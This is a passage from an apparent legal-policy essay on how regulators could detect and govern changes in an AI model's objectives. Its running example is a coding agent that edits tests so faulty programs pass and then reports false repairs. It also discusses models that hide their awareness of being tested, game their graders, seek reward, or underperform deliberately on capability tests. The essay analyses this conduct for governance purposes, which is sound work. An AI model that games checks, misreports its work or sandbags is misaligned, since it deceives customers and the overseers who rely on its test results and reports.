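Internal measurements might reveal something that a model's behavior in a test does not. As a model runs, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into readable text. One model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that contain the relevant information.

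Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Such findings could help a regulator decide which test results to trust. In a separate benchmark, auditing agents that used the method did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data of the model they were investigating.

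A fluent description of the model's thoughts could be wrong, because nothing in the training directly rewards the descriptions for being faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and a court should expect similar checks. Producing the descriptions also requires deep access to the model, since both halves of the translator begin as copies of it.

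Other internal tools have had mixed results. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. One tool, which altered the target's activations to make it more honest, reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%.

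The people who build these tools have become more modest about them. Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards safety work likely to produce results within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

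Yet the need for internal evidence is growing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's investigations of recent incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to what a court would ask about a director. For now, internal measurements can support a finding that a model's objective has changed, but they are too unreliable to establish that on their own.

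### What the developer's records can add

Training records can show how the pressures on a model changed. They include the grader's code, the mix of tasks, the prompts, the logs and the saved checkpoints. If the coding agent earned full marks for edited tests in thousands of training runs, that would be strong evidence of where its habit came from. Prompts matter as well as rewards, as the experiments on permission to hack showed.

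Records can also show whether a test was fair. If a developer trained a model on situations much like those in the test, a good score may show only that the model learned to handle those situations. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card to explain which of its alignment tests it built after training, and how training related to a test that tempted the model to cheat. A regulator would need to see the training data to check such an explanation.

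Intermediate checkpoints may contain evidence that later training conceals. Højmark and colleagues cite early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.8 that guessed what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. If such reasoning disappears from the final model, investigators can at least learn from the earlier checkpoints what to look for.

Still, the records describe the causes of a model's behaviour, and the same reward can produce different aims. They are also the hardest evidence for an outsider to get. A regulator would need legal power to demand them, and the law would have to require developers to preserve them before any dispute began. Handing over checkpoints is also risky, because anyone who steals one has the model. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them, so an inspection on the company's premises may be more realistic than sending copies to a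 court.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a regulator gives 76 questions to each of two versions of a model, the same number of scenarios as in the OLMo-3 study. The approved version shows some worrying trait on 25% of them, and the later version on 35%. The difference may be due to chance, because a different set of questions would have given slightly different results. If the two sets of answers are independent samples, the standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary:

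standard error = √[(0.25 × 0.75)/76 + (0.35 × 0.65)/76] ≈ 0.074

The gap of 0.10 is about 1.35 standard errors. If the versions were the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. Researchers commonly want about two standard errors before they call a difference real, so this result is too weak to establish a change. With 400 questions per version, the standard error falls to about 0.032 and the same gap is about 3.1 standard errors, which chance would produce only about once in 500 comparisons.

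The small test is also bad at finding real changes. If the true rate rose from 25% to 35%, a test with 76 questions would cross the usual threshold only about 27% of the time. With 400 questions, it would do so about 87% of the time.

Giving both versions the same questions can help because the regulator can then compare them question by question. Suppose the later version shows the trait on eight more of the 76 questions. If its behavior changed only on those eight, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it newly showed the trait on 20 questions and stopped showing it on 12, chance could plausibly explain the same net increase.

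Testing for many traits at once makes a false alarm more likely. The EU's Code of Practice lists ten propensities. If a regulator tested an unchanged model for ten independent traits, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that chance, the regulator could require a larger gap on each trait or retest any flagged trait with new questions.

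### Why a clear difference may not be a new objective

Statistics can show that two sets of scores differ, but not why. In the made-up example of test recognition, the fall from 32% to 8% would be almost nine standard errors with 400 tests per version, even though the model's behavior in real use had not changed. A later version may also score differently because it has learned a new skill, understands the questions better or writes longer answers that an AI judge rates differently. Adding more questions would not rule out any of these explanations.

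The regulator has to rule out other explanations by changing the evaluation. It can give both versions the same tools, check that each understands the rules, and have people review a sample of the automated judge's verdicts. It can also look for the same change in realistic work. If the coding agent edits tests more often in all these conditions, and its training records show that it was rewarded for doing so, a changed objective becomes the most plausible explanation.

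Even then, the evidence may not show what the new objective is. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might follow its grader because approval is its final aim, or because approval protects some other aim, for example by helping it avoid modification. Their measure does not distinguish the two. An objective-change rule could still apply, since it requires proof only that the model's choices have changed. But the regulator would struggle to predict what the model would do once nobody was grading it.

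### Who should have to prove it?

When evidence is this uncertain, the outcome will often depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law requires new approval if a trait becomes at least 10 percentage points more common. With a 76-question test, a regulator who must prove that there has been a change will usually fail, and a developer who must prove that there has not will usually fail too, even when the model is unchanged (see the table).

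| Questions per version | Chance of detecting a real rise from 25% to 35% | Range of real changes consistent with both versions scoring 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 27% | A fall of 14 points to a rise of 14 |
| 400 | 87% | A fall of 6 points to a rise of 6 |

Identical scores on a 76-question test cannot rule out a 10-point rise, but on a 400-question test they can. The party with the burden of proof therefore has a reason to run the larger test, while the other party may prefer a small one.

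A developer seeking permission to release a new version should bear the burden of proof, because it has the checkpoints, the records and the computing power, and it decides when to retrain. Nobody can prove that a model has no new aim anywhere, so the developer should only have to show that any change on a stated set of tests is below a stated size. The regulator should keep some of those tests secret so that the developer cannot train the model to pass them. In a case seeking a fine or damages, it would be fairer to make the accuser prove the change, as courts usually do, but the accuser should have a right to the developer's evidence.

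How large a shift must be to count should depend on the harm. A 10-point rise in flattery might justify a warning, while a far smaller rise in sabotage could be intolerable. If an agent carries out a million tasks a day and its rate of sabotage rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, it would commit about 100 more acts of sabotage every day. Yet with 54,000 test tasks for each version, the scale of OpenAI's simulation, the expected gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors, too small to establish a change. For rare and serious acts, a single confirmed case should therefore be enough to start an investigation, without waiting for statistical proof of a change.

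The law must also specify which version is the baseline. If each update is compared only with the last one, a developer could make five changes of 4 points each and never reach the 10-point limit. The FDA's practice of comparing each modified device with the original would prevent this.

False alarms delay useful improvements, including some that make a model safer. If the developer of the coding agent retrained it to stop editing tests, its choices would change sharply and the new version would need approval. The cheating version would stay in use in the meantime. Missing a real change can be much worse, because the changed model may act for millions of users before anyone notices.

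The balance also depends on how often objectives change. Suppose a test catches 80% of real changes and wrongly flags 5% of unchanged models. If 10 in every 100 updates involve a real change, the test will flag about 8 of those and 4 or 5 of the others. If only one in 100 does, about six out of seven flags will be false. Nobody yet knows the true proportion for commercial models, so it would be unwise to let one failed test block a release for long. A failed test could instead trigger a quick second test with new questions, and the release would be delayed longer only if the result held up or the possible harm was severe.

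## What could a workable rule bind?

Regulators who had to prove that a model's objective had changed would spend much of their time arguing over test results. A legislature could instead bind something easier to prove, such as a document, a reward, an act or the company that runs the system. The history of company law offers some guidance on that choice, but it is limited.

### Where the company comparison holds and where it breaks

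The comparison is strongest on drafting. Objects clauses lost much of their force because founders wrote their own limits and made them broad. AI developers have the same freedom when they describe what a system is for. They also have a better reason to write broadly, since a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, while a rubber company probably did not need thirty objects. A regulator could not require a narrow purpose for such a model without banning it.

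The comparison with company charters also holds for competition. The Qwen Team's monitored model made more clean repairs than the unmonitored one but had a lower pass rate. Customers who looked only at pass rates would choose the model that took shortcuts, so a developer that obeyed a strict rule could lose sales to one that did not. Regulators have one advantage with AI, because product laws such as the EU's AI Act apply to anyone who sells in the market, whereas a company needed a charter from only one state and could pick a lenient one.

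The comparison breaks down because an AI system's purpose can change without anyone deciding to change it. A company's objects are written down, and someone has to decide to change them. English shareholders did so by special resolution, which left a date, a vote and a document. But o3 became more attentive to its grader during training meant to raise capability, and researchers established this only afterwards. A developer cannot ask permission for a change it does not know it is making, so its legal duty has to start from something it does know, such as that it has retrained the model or that the model's scores have jumped.

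The old penalty, voidness, does not carry over well either. A court could refuse to enforce a void lease, but declaring an agent's edit to a test void would not undo it. The court could void the customer's contract with the developer, though that might leave the customer worse off, as voidness did for the unpaid suppliers in *Re Jon Beauforte*. A closer equivalent would be an order to withdraw the new version and return to an earlier checkpoint. Company law has no such remedy, because nobody can return a board of directors to an earlier state of mind. The order would work only where the developer controls every copy, because people who have downloaded an open model can keep using it.

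Company law did keep one broad limit on what companies may pursue. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that American states grant charters only for lawful purposes and that courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors who deliberately make their company break the law breach their duty of good faith, and some offenders are barred from serving as directors. "Any lawful business" is a very wide purpose, but legislatures have had little reason to drop the requirement that it be lawful. A limit on how an AI system may pursue its aims might last longer than a limit on the aims themselves. However, the limit on companies works mainly through their directors, which a model does not have.

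### Holding developers to what they publish

Developers already write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. A law could make these documents binding by requiring each developer to publish a specification, test its models against it, and answer to a consumer-protection authority if a model regularly departed from it.

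Parts of a workable rule already exist. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice submit a specification to the AI Office. California's unfair competition law covers misleading statements, and the state has invoked that law against OpenAI.

The developer of the coding agent might promise that, in no more than one task in 1,000, the agent will alter tests without being asked so that a faulty program passes. The developer would have to measure this rate before each release. The design's main attraction is that frequent test-editing would break the promise whether training had changed the agent's aim or only taught it a new skill.

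The promise needs a number because a model's conduct varies from one attempt to the next. Almost any developer would eventually break a promise of "never", and no court could easily say when one had broken a promise of "generally". A tester can check a number. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no edited tests in 3,000 independent tasks would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A clean result on that many tasks is therefore fairly good evidence that the developer has kept its promise, provided the agent does not behave better when it recognises a test.

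The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the promise. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, complain that companies' choices about what goes into these specifications are often opaque and get too little public input. A developer whose agent failed the test could also rewrite the specification to promise less, much as companies rewrote their objects clauses.

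Legislators could partly address this by listing the subjects on which every developer must make a testable commitment. They could also require notice and a review before a developer weakens a commitment, similar to the notice OpenAI must give before changing its mission. The law would have to make developers publish their commitments, since otherwise those who promised most would face the greatest liability and those who published nothing would face none. Companies would still write most of the commitments, so the law would enforce their standards of good behaviour more than the public's.

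### Regulating rewards and keeping records

A regulator could intervene earlier and control which behaviour developers reward in training. The nearest existing rules are China's ban on algorithmic models that induce addiction and the AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems document what their systems are designed to optimise for. A fuller rule would ban a short list of harmful rewards and require developers to preserve their graders, prompts, task mixes, logs and checkpoints.

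For the coding agent, the rule could specifically forbid a grader from giving full marks to an attempt that changed the tests, unless the task called for changing them. The developer could comply by locking the test files or restoring the originals before scoring. Inspectors would review the training if they found rewarded attempts in which the agent had changed the tests.

An inspector may not need long to find tampering. The Qwen Team saw tampering with expected test results in about 4% of training attempts. If another developer's rate were the same, an inspector who read 100 randomly chosen logs would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one case. The grader's records would then show whether that attempt earned a reward. This is much easier than proving that a learned objective has changed, but the inspector must be able to recognise tampering and trust that the logs are complete.

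But rewards do not determine what a model learns to pursue, as the coin-collecting agents showed. What a model pursues could also change even if the records look clean. For example, o3 became more reward-seeking with very little successful reward hacking.

This objection is strong against a law that requires approval for every new reward, but weaker against a short list of bans combined with a duty to keep records. In the experiments on hacking, closing loopholes in the grader prevented most of the wider misconduct. The records would help investigators explain a bad result later.

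A developer could still get around the bans by keeping the grader unchanged and choosing tasks where shortcuts score well. It could also buy a model that had learned to cheat elsewhere and do only harmless training itself. Each developer would have to pass the records on to the next, and regulators may struggle to obtain them from a supplier abroad.

### Requiring lawful conduct

O'Keefe and colleagues would leave an AI agent's goals largely to the people it works for but require it to pursue them within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the proposal, observes that they deliberately build on ordinary agency law. A human agent must generally follow the instructions of the person they represent, but has no duty to follow unlawful ones.

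Earlier scholars often imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code. O’Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. Future agents could look up new statutes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the agents themselves, which they admit would be a significant change in the law. People would have duties too: a statute might require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or hold a company strictly liable if it deploys an agent that breaks the law. They suspect that advance checks suit developers better than ordinary users, because there are few developers and they can more easily bear the cost. They see a particular need for advance checks in government, where legal immunity often blocks lawsuits after harm has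 occurred.

Many laws depend on intent, which seems to bring back the problem of finding out what a model is aiming at. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could weigh the agent's instructions, tendencies, reasoning and circumstances together. Alternatively, legislators could drop the requirement to prove a mental state for AI agents. For example, one American model law makes it an offence to obtain property by a written statement that is false or misleading, if the person knows this or is reckless about it. An agent that never makes such statements complies whatever its state of mind. A parallel rule for AI agents could prohibit making them when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

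That would cover part of what the coding agent does. Editing a test is not usually illegal, but if the agent tells a paying customer that it has repaired a fault when it has only changed the test, it has made a false statement to obtain money. The developer would have to train the agent not to make such reports and test whether it does. A complaint or a failed check would start a review, and the customer, a prosecutor or a regulator could take the developer to court.

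If an agent changed tests and reported only "all tests pass", its report would be literally true, and a court would have to decide whether it misled the customer. The developer could make that harder to prove by warning in the contract that the agent may change tests. If the developer used the agent only on its own software, there might be no deceived customer and no broken law. A rule that only required the agent to act lawfully would therefore miss some of the worrying behaviour.

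Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, accept that legal compliance is only a "lower bound" on good behaviour and does not replace regulation of the companies. They add that before an agent can follow "the law", someone must decide whose law applies, which areas of it count, how to interpret it and how certain compliance must be. Whose law applies can be unclear when an agent runs on servers in one country, works for a user in another and affects people in a third.

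In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers future agents that outperform people at most work. These agents would have to follow the law, but they would also use it to make contracts and go to court, and they would help to write, interpret and enforce it. Kolt warns that they could become able to reshape legal doctrine. The Pennsylvania Railroad did something similar when it used its influence over the legislature to get around its charter.

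O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to companies' own values because elected legislatures make it and independent courts settle disputes about it. This is a good answer to Kolt as long as people control those institutions. Kolt thinks people can and should shape the law, but that humans and AI agents may eventually reshape it together. The worry that an agent will influence the law is remote if it repairs software, but much less so if it drafts regulations.

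### Retesting after a jump in capability

Capability is usually easier to measure than aims, so a law could use it as a trigger. Developers could keep improving their models, but after a large gain in capability they would have to retest how the model tends to behave. The objective-change rule would instead require a review when the model's objective changed.

The best argument for a capability trigger is an agent whose objective was always to make tests pass, and which began to cheat once it learned how. A rule about objectives would not apply to this agent, but the jump in its pass rate would set off the trigger. The developer would then have to give the approved and new versions the same tasks and the same tools for editing tests, and report how often each version used those tools. A testing agency could stop the release if cheating had become much more common.

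Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed laws that overlap with this design. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for several risks, including loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow their capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

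In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its wait is probably shorter because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

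A waiting period gives testers time but does not specify what to look for or what to do if they find it. Retesting would provide both. The speed limit's advantage is that it applies inside the company. If the developer never sold the coding agent but used it to write software for training its successor, a rule that applied only on release would not cover this use, even though edited tests could hide faults in the next model's training. Evaluators with employee-like access could also see checkpoints and records that outsiders normally cannot.

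A rule that relies on government testing needs an agency that can test models on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Legislators could instead bar release until the evaluation is finished, but then an understaffed agency would also delay safe models. The institute suggests that because there are about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

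A capability trigger would also miss changes in behavior that come without a jump in scores. Two versions of the coding agent could pass the same share of tests and behave very differently elsewhere because of one sentence in their training prompts. Regulators could address this by retesting after any substantial retraining or at fixed intervals, though this would require more tests.

Developers would have an incentive to split a large gain into several small ones or to make a model underperform on the capability test. The regulator can catch gradual gains by comparing each version with the last one it approved. Underperformance is harder to catch, since some models can already underperform deliberately without being detected. Testers would need enough access to draw out the model's best work.

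### Purpose clauses for companies run by AI

A legislature could also apply the purpose clause to the company that operates the AI system. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes that an advanced AI system run the daily business of an operating company. A holding company controlled by a person would own and direct the operating company, bear ultimate liability, and be able to veto its decisions or shut it down. Brensing, an independent researcher at the AGI Rights Project, intends the structure to work whether or not AI systems are conscious, and is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

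The operating company's articles would bar it from working on weapons or violating human rights. Half of its net profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible legal recognition of artificial entities. It would keep the other half for stability and "capability expansion".

The system could become more capable while the company's purpose stayed fixed. This is close to the objective-change rule, but it restricts the company instead of the model. Changing the purpose would require a public justification, a consultation and an external review. Independent auditors would check compliance every year, and a systematic, unjustified departure from the purpose would automatically return control to the holding company.

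Suppose one of these companies ran the coding agent, and the company's articles said its purpose was to repair customers' software. If the agent often edited tests instead, auditors could find that the company was departing from that purpose without having to decide what the model was pursuing. They would have to examine actual repairs, because the edited tests would make the pass rate look excellent. Retraining the agent would not by itself trigger a review, so the cheating might continue until the next audit.

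Enforcement is the weak point. The holding company can step in, but the person who controls it may profit from the cheating. Brensing relies heavily on publicity and damage to the company's reputation. Benefit corporations have a similar problem, since the people their purpose is meant to help usually cannot sue. A legislature could strengthen this design by requiring a public body's consent to any change of purpose, as English charity law does. Even then, founders could start with a purpose as broad as "software services", or move the agent to an ordinary company.

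Critics of legal personhood for AI also fear that people would use a separate company to avoid liability. Brensing replies that the holding company stays liable, and that courts can look past a company's separate identity when people use it to evade their obligations. This is only partly reassuring, because a holding company with no money can't pay damages. Compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would help more.

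*How to Count AIs* also proposes companies that people own and AIs run, but these "A-corps" would have no fixed purpose. Each would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise a contract or payment only if it carried that certificate. Every recognised contract or payment could then be traced to a particular company and its human owners.

The AIs in charge of an A-corp could pursue their own goals, but liability would restrain them. Nearly every goal takes money and computing power, so AI managers would try to avoid paying damages and would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and eventually fail. The survivors would therefore tend to have coherent goals and respond to legal penalties, even if none of their AIs cared about the law.

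This depends on people discovering the harm. Suppose each fake repair saves an A-corp $100 in computing costs, and each one that a customer discovers costs it $2,000 in damages. Faking repairs pays as long as customers discover fewer than 5% of the fakes. A retrained agent that hid its edits better would make cheating more profitable without any change in the law or the company's goals. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough for agents that act very quickly and at large scale, and make decisions people cannot interpret.

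Brensing's design is better for limiting what an AI-run company pursues, if someone enforces the clause. The A-corp makes it easier to identify who should pay, and it does not require anyone to foresee the right purpose. Under either design, the developer of an ordinary coding agent would first have to set up an unusual kind of company.

### How the designs compare

The table applies each design to the coding agent that has begun to edit tests.

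| Design | What the developer or operator must do | What triggers a review | Who enforces it | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Promise a maximum rate of test-editing and measure it | A rate above the promise, or a weaker promise | Consumer-protection authority | Make vague promises |
| Rewards and records | Stop rewarding edited tests and keep training records | Rewarded attempts that changed the tests | Inspectors | Choose tasks where other shortcuts pay |
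| Lawful conduct | Take care that the agent does not deceive customers | A false report of a repair | Customers, prosecutors or regulators | Warn customers in the contract |
| Retest after capability gains | Compare the new version's conduct with the approved one's | A jump in the pass rate | Testing agency | Hide or split up the gain |
| Purpose clause | Keep the company to repairing software | An audit that finds fake repairs | Holding company and auditors | Write a broad purpose |

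None of these designs requires a court to decide what the agent was really pursuing, but as a result each can miss a change of objective that does not affect the document, reward, act or score it covers.

For this agent, the specification and the retest would work best together. The specification would give the testing agency an agreed limit on test-editing to apply, and the retest would require a check that otherwise might not happen until a customer complained. Training records would be fairly easy to add and would help the developer decide whether to fix the grader or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

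Requiring lawful conduct matters more for agents that handle money, personal data or government powers, where existing law already forbids much of the harm. The purpose clause adds little for a coding agent that thousands of companies use, because each company would need its own clause, and the developer that retrains the agent might have none.
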